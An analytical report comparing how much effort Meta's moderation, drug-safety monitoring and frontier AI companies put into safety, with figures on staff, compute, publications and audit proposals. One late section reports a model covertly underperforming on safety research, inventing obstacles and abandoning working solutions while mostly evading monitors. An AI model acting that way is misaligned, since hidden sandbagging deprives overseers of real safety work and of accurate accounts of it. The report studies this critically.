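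By then or soon afterwards, language models had replaced about half of all human reviews at Meta, the Financial Times reported. The share should reach 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the change should save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says its models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and catch 10 percent more violations. One insider said the models still remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

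If Meta's numbers are right, this fits the Gordon–Loeb model, which predicts a smaller budget and lower risk when safety work becomes cheaper. But Meta chose the tests, and it has a reason to accept weak evidence because it stands to save billions. The damage from cutting too many reviewers may also take time to appear. Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers, so with fewer reviewers it will have fewer examples of new kinds of abuse.

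*Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that Meta also plans to have AI take over staff reviews of its products' privacy and societal risks. The two kinds of cut are even harder to tell apart here, because when a reviewer fails to object to a new feature, there is no record like the appeals that reveal a moderator's mistakes.

The best available measure of results is prevalence, an estimate of how much of what users see breaks the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that prevalence stayed steady for most kinds of content in late 2025 and that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of posts. Both findings are reassuring, although 0.1 percent of 200 billion posts would be 200 million mistakes. Prevalence depends on the rules, because a post that Meta now permits no longer counts as a violation.

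The way Meta measures prevalence can change even when its rules stay the same. Its estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, which Meta attributes to better training of the reviewers who label the samples. Meta will soon use AI for some of this measurement too. If reported prevalence then falls, outsiders won't know whether the new moderators are better or the new measurements are more lenient.

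To tell whether a platform is putting less effort into moderation or doing the same work for less money, researchers would need to have people label random samples of posts each year under the same rules. They would also need the platform's spending on automated moderation, including compute, and its rate of wrongful removals. The EU reports provide part of this. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that platforms must disclose the error rates of their automated systems and have used a common reporting format since February 2026. It doesn't list spending among the disclosures. The law lets approved researchers use internal data to study whether a platform's safeguards work, so they could label the samples themselves.

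## Drug safety monitoring after approval

Drug companies have had to report harm from their products to regulators for decades, whereas large online platforms have had to publish regular figures on their EU moderators only since 2023. Drug companies also can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Approval depends on trials that miss many harms, so companies must keep looking for harm once patients are taking the drug. They do this by collecting and studying reports of harm, which is called pharmacovigilance.

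### Why trials miss rare harms

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, and 3,000 patients take it before approval. Each patient has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of escaping, so the chance that they all escape is

(9,999/10,000)^3,000 = 0.74

If a drug causes liver failure in about one in 10,000 patients, its trials will probably not produce a single case. About 100 cases will occur if a million patients later take it.

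| Patients who take the drug in trials | Chance of seeing no case |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

Even in a trial of 30,000 patients, a single case of harm could easily be mistaken for chance. Most of the pivotal trials behind approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. Harm that takes a year to develop won't appear in a six-month trial of any size.

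It is even harder to notice that a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. Suppose 1 percent of patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.5 percent. With 1,500 patients in each group, about 22 on the drug and 15 on a placebo would have heart attacks, on average. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Yet the drug would cause 5,000 heart attacks among a million patients, and a doctor who treated one of those heart attacks would have little reason to suspect the drug.

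Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 32 percent had a safety event during a median follow-up of 11.7 years (Brennan 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The events were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and 59 FDA safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years (PCOM Library, *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*).

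The share of drugs with a safety event after approval depends on what counts as an event. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 69 percent of 52 cancer drugs had a later safety action. Most of those actions added to the label's ordinary list of warnings, a kind of change that Downing and colleagues didn't count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23 percent) had an event they would have counted.

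### What companies must do

US manufacturers must tell the FDA about every serious and unexpected reaction to their drugs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* explains. They must do so within 15 days of learning of it. EU rules allow 15 days for serious reactions and 90 days for others. Company staff record what happened in each case, judge how serious it was and ask the doctor for missing details, so the work grows with the number of patients.

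In 2008 the FDA received more than 530,000 adverse event reports, about 94 percent of them through manufacturers, according to U.S. Pharmacist. Experts believe the reporting system captures only a small portion of all harm from drugs. Publicity about a drug can increase the number of reports even when the number of injuries hasn't changed. Case reports are therefore best for detecting unusual injuries, such as sudden liver failure, and bad for detecting common ones, such as heart attacks.

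Every company that sells medicines in the EU must have a qualified person who is responsible for pharmacovigilance, lives in the EU and is available at all times. If reports arrive late, regulators have a named individual to question.

A new medicine in the EU needs a risk-management plan too. The plan lists known risks, suspected risks and important gaps in knowledge, such as the drug's effects in pregnancy, and explains what the company will do about each. Japan has similar plans, and *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* follows 38 of them for eight years after approval. The number of known risks rose from 155 to 198, while 52 of the 59 original gaps in knowledge were still listed at the end. Companies seem to have been much better at adding risks than at answering open questions.

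Some of those questions need a new study. Regulators may approve a promising cancer drug on early evidence if the company agrees to supply the rest later. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* covers 26 such medicines, whose makers had to complete 35 further pieces of research. The median time from approval to the last due date was almost four years.

A required study can also cost money without revealing much. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviews 24 studies, none of which had a comparison group. Researchers could therefore count heart attacks among patients but couldn't tell whether the drug had caused any extra ones.

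### What companies spend

The best spending figures are from 2003. Ridley, Kramer and colleagues (2006) surveyed large drug companies for *Spending on postapproval drug safety* and found that they spent an average of $56 million each on safety after approval that year, or 0.3 percent of sales. Reuters Events' *Is more money the answer to improved drug safety monitoring?* (2006) reports that 11 of the 25 invited companies answered, with combined sales equal to 71 percent of those of the top 20 manufacturers. Companies spent 15.6 percent of sales on research and development in 2003, or about $50 for every dollar spent on monitoring approved drugs for safety.

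Ridley and colleagues estimated that the top 20 manufacturers spent $800 million in total, assuming that companies outside the survey spent the same share of sales. That estimate may be too high, since a company that neglects safety has little reason to answer a survey about it. The industry's trade association also helped pay for the research. Still, the average company spent more than twice the $22.1 million budget of the FDA's drug safety office.

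The 0.3 percent excludes trials before approval, and much of the purpose of those trials is to test safety. The figure should therefore be compared with what an AI company spends on monitoring, not with its total safety spending.

Ridley doubted that companies should simply spend more on the existing system and preferred to add complementary systems. His co-author Hugh Tilson told FDAnews that whether companies spend too little or too much "isn't the right question" and called for a systematic review of how the system works.

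A later industry survey, described in Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Per-product spending can top $2.5 million, finds Cutting Edge Information*, gives costs per product instead of a share of sales. These figures don't show whether budgets have grown since 2003, because that also depends on how many products each company sold. In the survey, 57 percent of companies outsourced case handling, more than any other safety task.

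Software is also well suited to handling cases, but there are few public figures on how much it saves. If half of a $56 million budget pays for handling cases and software halves that cost, the company can handle the same number of cases with a budget of $42 million. As with automated moderation, a smaller budget wouldn't necessarily mean less protection. The company could instead spend the $14 million it saves on studies with comparison groups, which can detect harms that case reports miss.

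### Vioxx and the law of 2007

The US company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a trial published the next year, patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. A large trial against a placebo could have settled the question, but the FDA had no power to order one once Vioxx was on sale. The FDA and Merck took more than a year to negotiate a warning on the label.

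In a Merck trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, 46 of the 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, and its shares lost about $27 billion in value in a day. In 2005 David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

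Merck won most of the lawsuits that reached trial, partly because it is hard to prove what caused one person's heart attack. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to resolve most of the rest, one of the largest settlements in the industry's history. The settlement comes to between $35,000 and $55,000 for each extra case in Graham's estimate. Many of those cases were fatal, so Merck probably bore only a small share of the cost of the harm.

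The settlement also equaled only about two years of Vioxx sales, which were $2.5 billion in 2003. If Merck had withdrawn the drug two years earlier, it would have lost roughly that much revenue and avoided only part of the settlement. A company may therefore lose money if it looks hard for harm in a successful product and finds it. This is a reason to let a regulator decide which studies a company must do.

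In September 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to require companies to study a serious risk of an approved drug, to order label changes and to fine companies that didn't comply. Before then, the agency could usually only ask a company to agree in writing to a safety study, according to *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017).

The FDA's own safety effort grew after the law. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that the FDA's office for monitoring drugs in use had expanded its safety management positions from 9 to 25, though high turnover made it hard for the managers to gain experience. It is harder to say whether companies' effort grew, because the survey by Ridley and colleagues covers the year before the withdrawal.

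### How many required studies companies finish

Steven Woloshin and colleagues examined follow-up studies from 2009 and 2010, of which there were 614, according to The Rheumatologist. Mezher reports that after five to six years, companies had completed 54 percent of the studies, 25 percent were delayed or still running, and 20 percent had not started.

FDA officials objected that the 20 percent included studies that companies had begun and later ended, or that the agency had cancelled. The count also mixed legal requirements with voluntary commitments. By the officials' count, 88 percent of requirements were on schedule in 2015. A study that a company hasn't begun is still on schedule if its start date hasn't passed, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to.

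The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, published in April 2026, counts 1,636 open requirements at the end of September 2024. Of these, 70 percent were on schedule, but companies hadn't yet begun more than half of the studies in that group. The main types of requirement differed considerably:

| Purpose of the required study | Open studies | Off schedule |
|---|---|---|
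| Investigate a serious risk (2007 law) | 885 | 25% |
| Study the drug in children | 620 | 41% |
| Confirm the benefit after accelerated approval | 113 | 17% |

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug before it has fully shown that patients benefit. The follow-up studies for these drugs may run late less often than others because the company could lose the approval if it doesn't confirm the benefit. The company must also report progress about every six months instead of once a year. But the difference may also arise because some types of study are harder than others. For example, recruiting children can be slow.

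Progress is easier to judge from studies that have had several years to finish. Of the 316 requirements that the FDA set in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 35 percent by September 2024, and 24 percent were delayed. The FDA had released companies from another 20 percent, usually because a study was no longer feasible or useful. The rest were waiting to start, running on time or under review. A delay isn't always the company's fault, and the FDA judges most studies by their original schedule even if it has since agreed to a later date.

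Companies had fulfilled 69 percent of their voluntary commitments from the same year, about twice the share for requirements. The FDA may reserve requirements for the longest and most difficult studies, so the difference doesn't mean that voluntary commitments work better.

Maximilian Siebert and colleagues report a more favourable figure, finding that companies had completed 86 percent of 88 follow-up trials for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. The sample is small compared with the roughly 300 requirements the FDA sets each year. *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) also reports that companies published the results of 75 percent of the completed safety trials, compared with 94 percent of the trials testing whether a drug works.

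Weak enforcement probably contributes to the delays. Woloshin and colleagues knew of no fines issued in the law's first ten years. Mezher found one warning letter since 2012, which went to Merck over a study of its diabetes drugs. The law caps fines at $10 million per proceeding, a small sum for a company whose drug earns billions. The FDA could go further and stop the drug's sale, but that would also hurt patients who need it.

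The law may still have helped uncover harms sooner. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a study by Doernberg and colleagues of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. The time to a drug's first safety action was an estimated 60 percent shorter after the law, with a margin of error from 85 percent shorter to 7 percent longer. This estimate is too imprecise to support the headline's "largely unchanged." Among the 91 drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Other changes over the same period could explain part of that fall.

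### Approvals just before a deadline

The timing of a drug's release may also affect safety. Since 1992, the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and in return has promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. Vioxx was one of the drugs approved at the deadline. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

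Carpenter admitted that he had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's records had errors too. His corrected figures, in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others. Those are about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings could change the result considerably.

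*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems with drugs approved just before the deadline, in data covering a longer period. The paper suggests that hurried reviewers neglect the last steps, such as wording the label and planning how to manage risks. A missed deadline is obvious at once and can threaten the agency's funding, while the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear.

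Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli also dispute this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They report that the link is neither robust nor statistically significant once they correct errors in the data and account for other differences between drugs. For example, a drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review and so be more likely to reach the deadline. It would also cause more harm later, even if nobody had rushed the review.

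Evidence from other countries supports Carpenter's side. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. Regulators may leave the most difficult applications until the end of the year, so this doesn't prove that rushing is the cause either, but it makes that explanation more plausible than the 2008 study could alone.

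Even if rushed approvals cause harm, the deadlines may be worth keeping because patients get useful drugs sooner. If rushing mainly weakens the last steps of a review, the FDA could protect those steps without slowing the whole review. An AI company could do the same by finishing its safety tests before it announces a launch date.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies also face harms that are too rare to appear in tests. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 tasks, the company will probably not see this in a test of 3,000 tasks, but a million tasks a day will produce about 100 accidents a day. The company can learn of these accidents much faster than a drug company could, and it may have detailed logs it can search for earlier cases. But it also has less time, because it may replace a model within months, while a drug stays the same for decades. Harm that builds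 up over a year could become visible only after several newer models have replaced the old one.

Some AI harms may resemble the heart attacks from Vioxx more than liver failure. If a chatbot made depression slightly more common among its users, individual complaints wouldn't reveal it, because many people become depressed anyway. The company would need to compare similar groups of people, for example by randomly giving some users a version that encourages them to take breaks.

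Drug regulators have the most power before approval, because a company can't sell a drug without finishing its main trials. Once the drug is on sale, the regulator has less power over the remaining studies, and many run late. Most AI products don't need approval, so a rule that only required AI companies to monitor their products would give regulators the weaker power that drug regulators have after approval.

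AI also lacks the standard reports of harm used in drug safety. Drug companies report side effects to common databases using a shared medical dictionary, so a regulator can compare one painkiller with another. The reporting duties in new AI laws are much narrower. Researchers can also use prescription records to find out years later whether people who took a drug had more heart attacks than people who didn't. Similar studies of chatbots would be harder because hospital records rarely include which chatbot a patient was using.

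## Public figures on AI companies' safety staff, compute and research

Ridley and colleagues could ask drug companies for their safety budgets and divide them by sales. Outsiders estimating a similar share for AI companies have to rely on staff lists, research papers, job advertisements and a few figures the companies have released. These sources can lead to very different estimates for the same company.

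### How many people work on safety

The best-known count of safety staff at leading AI companies is an estimate that Olson (2026) called rough, published in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

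Safety staff numbers vary widely around the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 safety staff between them. The low figure for xAI is plausible, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

Olson's counting method isn't public, so nobody else can tell which jobs she included. Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, content reviewers and policy staff could all count as safety staff. If she left out 300 reviewers and policy staff, for example, including them would raise the share from 3.4 to about 6 percent.

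The share can also change quickly. According to Mentat, news reports three days after the column said that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share of employees would fall by almost half.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers the whole field, gives much lower numbers for the same companies. It counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety across 67 active organisations, including universities, charities and government institutes. Only 90 of the 600 are at the large AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50.

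| Company | Figures reported with Olson's count, 2026 | Field count, 2025 | Answer to the Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 | 15 | Named teams, no number |
| Anthropic | – | 40 | Named teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | – | 30 | – |
| Meta | – | 5 | Named teams, no number |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | "10+" |

The two counts for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, because the field count includes only teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability. Someone who maintains ChatGPT's filters could be on Olson's list but not in the field count.

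The field count is probably too low even by its own definition. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. One reader said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that the author kept raising his estimates for past years as he found people who had already been working in the field. The reader calculated that if that pattern continues, the real total would be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that a change in his model explained part of the increase.

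This count gives a rough trend. The author estimated 300 technical safety workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, and the curve he fitted to his data since 2010 grows by 21 percent a year. A reader compared this with data suggesting that the number of capability researchers grows by 30 to 40 percent a year. If that number grew by 35 percent a year, the ratio of safety to capability researchers would fall by about a tenth every year.

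That comparison may be too pessimistic. The author's model assumes every organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. The trend also covers the whole field, and company teams could have grown faster or slower.

Asking the companies directly has also produced few figures. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies roughly how many full-time equivalent technical staff their safety teams had, with each person counted once. Five returned the survey, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Those staff work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and not on long-term research.

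OpenAI answered with a list of eight subteams and projects, Anthropic with four teams "and more", and Meta with two. These companies surely know roughly how many people are on each team, so they must have preferred not to publish the numbers. They may want to hide them from competitors or may expect the numbers to look small.

### One week of compute at Anthropic

Anthropic has been more open about compute. It reported that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The safety share was about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research, in which AI systems do much of the work themselves.

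These two figures limit how large the AI-driven part could have been. If it had been more than half of all R&D compute, its safety work alone would have exceeded 6 percent of the total. If it was a fifth, safety work took 4.5 percent of the remaining compute.

Anthropic defined safety work narrowly. It counted work with mixed purposes as capability work and left out the classifiers that guard its products against misuse. Dean and Larsen illustrate how much the classifiers could matter with an imaginary company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers. The other research is 6 percent of R&D compute, similar to Anthropic's figure. Adding the classifiers to both safety work and the total raises the share to 11 percent.

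According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort. The caution is reasonable, though it also suits a company with a low share. A researcher can spend a week reading transcripts of a model's mistakes and use hardly any compute, while a training run occupies thousands of chips.

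For the same reason, data from a single week can be misleading. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in a week, including 6 for safety and 40 for a large training run. When the run ends and the company lends those chips to its customers for a while, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent, although the safety researchers have no more compute than before.

Anthropic also released figures on its monitoring, which show how much safety work a headcount can miss. In August 2026 one system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. Another system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Only the 50 or so most urgent reach a person. If each took an hour to review, those 50 would take one employee little more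 than a week.

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how their researchers divide their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital, such as chips, instead of wages. If capital's share rises quickly, a company could greatly expand its safety research without hiring anyone, or its capability research without changing its staff ratio.

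### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

Anthropic's 6 percent looks small next to OpenAI's July 2023 pledge. Gan recounts that OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The promise was for a fixed amount of compute, so the project's share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year, tripled that every year, and gave the project 20 units each year. The project's share would fall from 20 percent to 6.7, 2.2 and finally 0.7 percent. The wording could also mean 20 units spread over the four years. At 5 units a year, the share would fall from 5 percent to below 0.2 percent.

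OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment for this work and dissolved it in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI's managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute never came close to 20 percent.

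This is fairly strong evidence that the team got much less compute than it expected, because Leike's public statement supports the unnamed sources. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal promise, which had three years left to run and didn't say how much compute was due each year. Other OpenAI teams took over alignment work, and their compute might count toward the 20 percent. Outsiders would need the company's records to settle the question.

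A pledge that nobody can check is also easy to make. The same problem would affect a more ambitious target that Gan cites. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues wanted at least one third of AI R&D spending to go to safety and ethical use.

### Papers and job advertisements

Anyone can repeat a count of publications, unlike a count of staff or compute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Google language model used each title to estimate the probabilities that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one. The analysis then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

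The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The author had expected Anthropic to do best.

The falling share of Anthropic's posts that are about safety doesn't necessarily mean the company is doing less safety research. If a company publishes 20 posts in one year, 10 of them on safety, and 50 posts two years later, 15 of them on safety, the safety share drops from 50 to 30 percent even though the number of safety posts rises by half. The author suggests that Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal.

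The counts are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, about six a year, so one post can move a year's share by 17 percentage points. A title may also be a poor guide to the work behind it. Each publication counts equally, whether it took two people a month or 20 people a year, and a blog's front page and an index of papers have different rules for what they include. The author thinks the Google DeepMind figure reflects how researchers spend their time better than the other two do, but even that figure misses any capability research the company keeps secret.

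Job advertisements show where a company wants to grow. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified open positions in early March 2026 for Epoch AI. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs, including engineers who help customers adopt AI, made up 31 percent at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent.

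Denain and Hutcheson don't count safety jobs separately, but their data can be used to estimate the most openings OpenAI could have had in safety research. Its 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its list, so the list had about 700 positions, including about 50 in research and 200 in sales. Even if every research opening had been for safety, OpenAI would have been advertising about four sales jobs for each safety research job. Safety jobs outside research, such as reviewing flagged conversations, would be in other categories.

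Denain and Hutcheson point out that one job listing can lead to ten hires or none, and that 20 openings could be for a large team or one that doesn't exist yet. Companies may also recruit well-known researchers without advertising. The figures still suggest that both companies were expanding their sales teams quickly, which lowers the share of staff who work on safety unless safety hiring keeps pace.

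### What a securities filing can add

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its finances and can face lawsuits if the description is misleading. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore deserves more trust than a blog post. According to the filing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

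That duty doesn't set a minimum safety budget, and American accounting rules don't require companies to disclose what they spend on safety. A company has to report its total research and development spending, but it doesn't have to list safety research separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main points from the filing, and none gives a figure for safety spending or staff.

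He said Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. One percent of those commitments would be about $8 billion, so even a small safety share could pay for a great deal of research, and rounding that share to the nearest percentage point could hide billions of dollars.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible to investors. If he is right, companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their safety figures. They benefit from calling a project safety research when talking to regulators and recruits, and from calling the same project product development when talking to shareholders.

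### Why the figures don't add up to one ratio

The four percentages that look most alike measure different things:

| Figure | What counts as safety | Share of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | Full-time safety staff, not defined | All staff at four companies | March 2026 |
| About 6% | Safety work, without mixed work or classifiers | Anthropic's R&D compute | One week in July 2026 |
| About 12% | The same | Anthropic's compute for AI-driven research | The same week |
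| 20% | Work on aligning superintelligence | Compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Promised over four years |

No company has reported both the share of its staff and the share of its compute that go to safety, so combining the two public figures gives only a hypothetical share of spending. For a company that spends half its research budget on compute and half on staff, 6 percent of compute and 3.4 percent of staff come to 4.7 percent of the budget. If compute takes 80 percent of the budget, they come to 5.5 percent. The staff share is an average that combines OpenAI's roughly 200 safety workers with xAI's two or three, and it counts salespeople and lawyers in the total. The compute share is Anthropic's alone and excludes compute used to serve customers.

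Adding publications would increase the double counting, because staff use compute to produce papers. A project with five researchers, a thousand chips and one published paper would count three times.

A usable ratio would need one company's safety staff, safety compute and payments to outsiders, all in dollars, for the same period and under the same definition of safety. Anthropic's compute figure comes closest to being usable in such a ratio, but no matching staff figure is public. The only public number for Anthropic's safety staff is one man's guess of 40 people, from the year before the compute figure.

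Comparisons between companies are hardly more reliable. Measured by published research, OpenAI has been improving while Anthropic has been getting worse. In the 2025 field count, Anthropic has almost three times as many safety researchers as OpenAI, but the 2026 figures suggest that OpenAI has more than Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. The gap between xAI and the other three holds under any sensible definition, but the order of the other three depends on which definition is used.

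### When equal compute buys unequal work

Even a perfectly accurate figure for the share of staff and compute devoted to safety could mislead, because AI systems now do part of the research and may put less effort into some of it. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

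To measure the problem, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks framed as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

If completed work rises in proportion to compute, a company with such a model would need 60 percent more compute to get the same amount of safety work done. If the company gave safety 12 percent of its AI-driven research compute, as Anthropic did in its July week, and its model had the same gap as OpenAI's, safety work would make up only about 8 percent of what gets completed. There is no evidence that Claude has this gap, so the calculation shows only how large the effect could be.

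OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some safety research looks bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors so that researchers can improve the monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The gap could therefore be much smaller for safety work that raises no such doubts, such as testing whether a filter blocks questions about poisons.

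The hidden underperformance is more worrying than a refusal because a company can give a refused task to a person or another model, but it may take a poor result as a sign that the research idea was bad. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company didn't find the exact cause, so it can't be sure that its next model won't have the same problem. Companies that report compute shares could also report their models' performance on matched tasks like these, which would make the shares easier to interpret.

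### Proposals for audited compute figures

Several researchers want companies to publish their compute shares regularly and have outsiders check them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any agreement to slow AI development would need such checks. An auditor would have to confirm that the chips it can see are being used as the company claims, and that the company has no others. Otherwise, a company could promise to limit its research but continue it on unmonitored hardware.

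Dean and Larsen set out how this might work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, when, on what kind of chip and with which data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs into capability work and other work, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the shares, for example every two weeks, along with its method, its likely error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects.
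4. An independent auditor checks the results.

The company would choose the 30 projects at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capability category really went to capability research, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project (1 − 0.9^30). If only 1 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be 26 percent. A sample would therefore probably expose large-scale relabelling, as long as readers can recognise capability research from a short description. Gan notes that telling the two kinds of research apart is harder than detecting how much compute a company uses.

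Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. They believe stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percentage points. That would be accurate enough to confirm a drastic slowdown, such as the cut in capability research from 66 to 20 percent of compute in their example. But it would be too large an error for measuring safety research, which might take only 4 percent of a company's compute.

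The proposals have this weakness because they are meant to limit capability research, not to measure safety effort. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computation as negligible, which makes sense for slowing AI down. A measure of safety effort would have to count them, since a team of 50 people who investigate accidents might use almost no compute. Public disclosure is also optional in Lifland's version, because auditors could enforce a limit without it. Customers, investors and researchers who want to compare companies would need the published figures.

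To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks required by SB 53, a California law, and later move them into financial disclosures, where mistakes carry more liability. Anthropic has taken a voluntary step in this direction. It has promised to admit outside evaluators and wants them to also monitor measures like its compute shares.

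An early attempt at outside checking shows how difficult it could be. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it split compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had drawn any conclusions.

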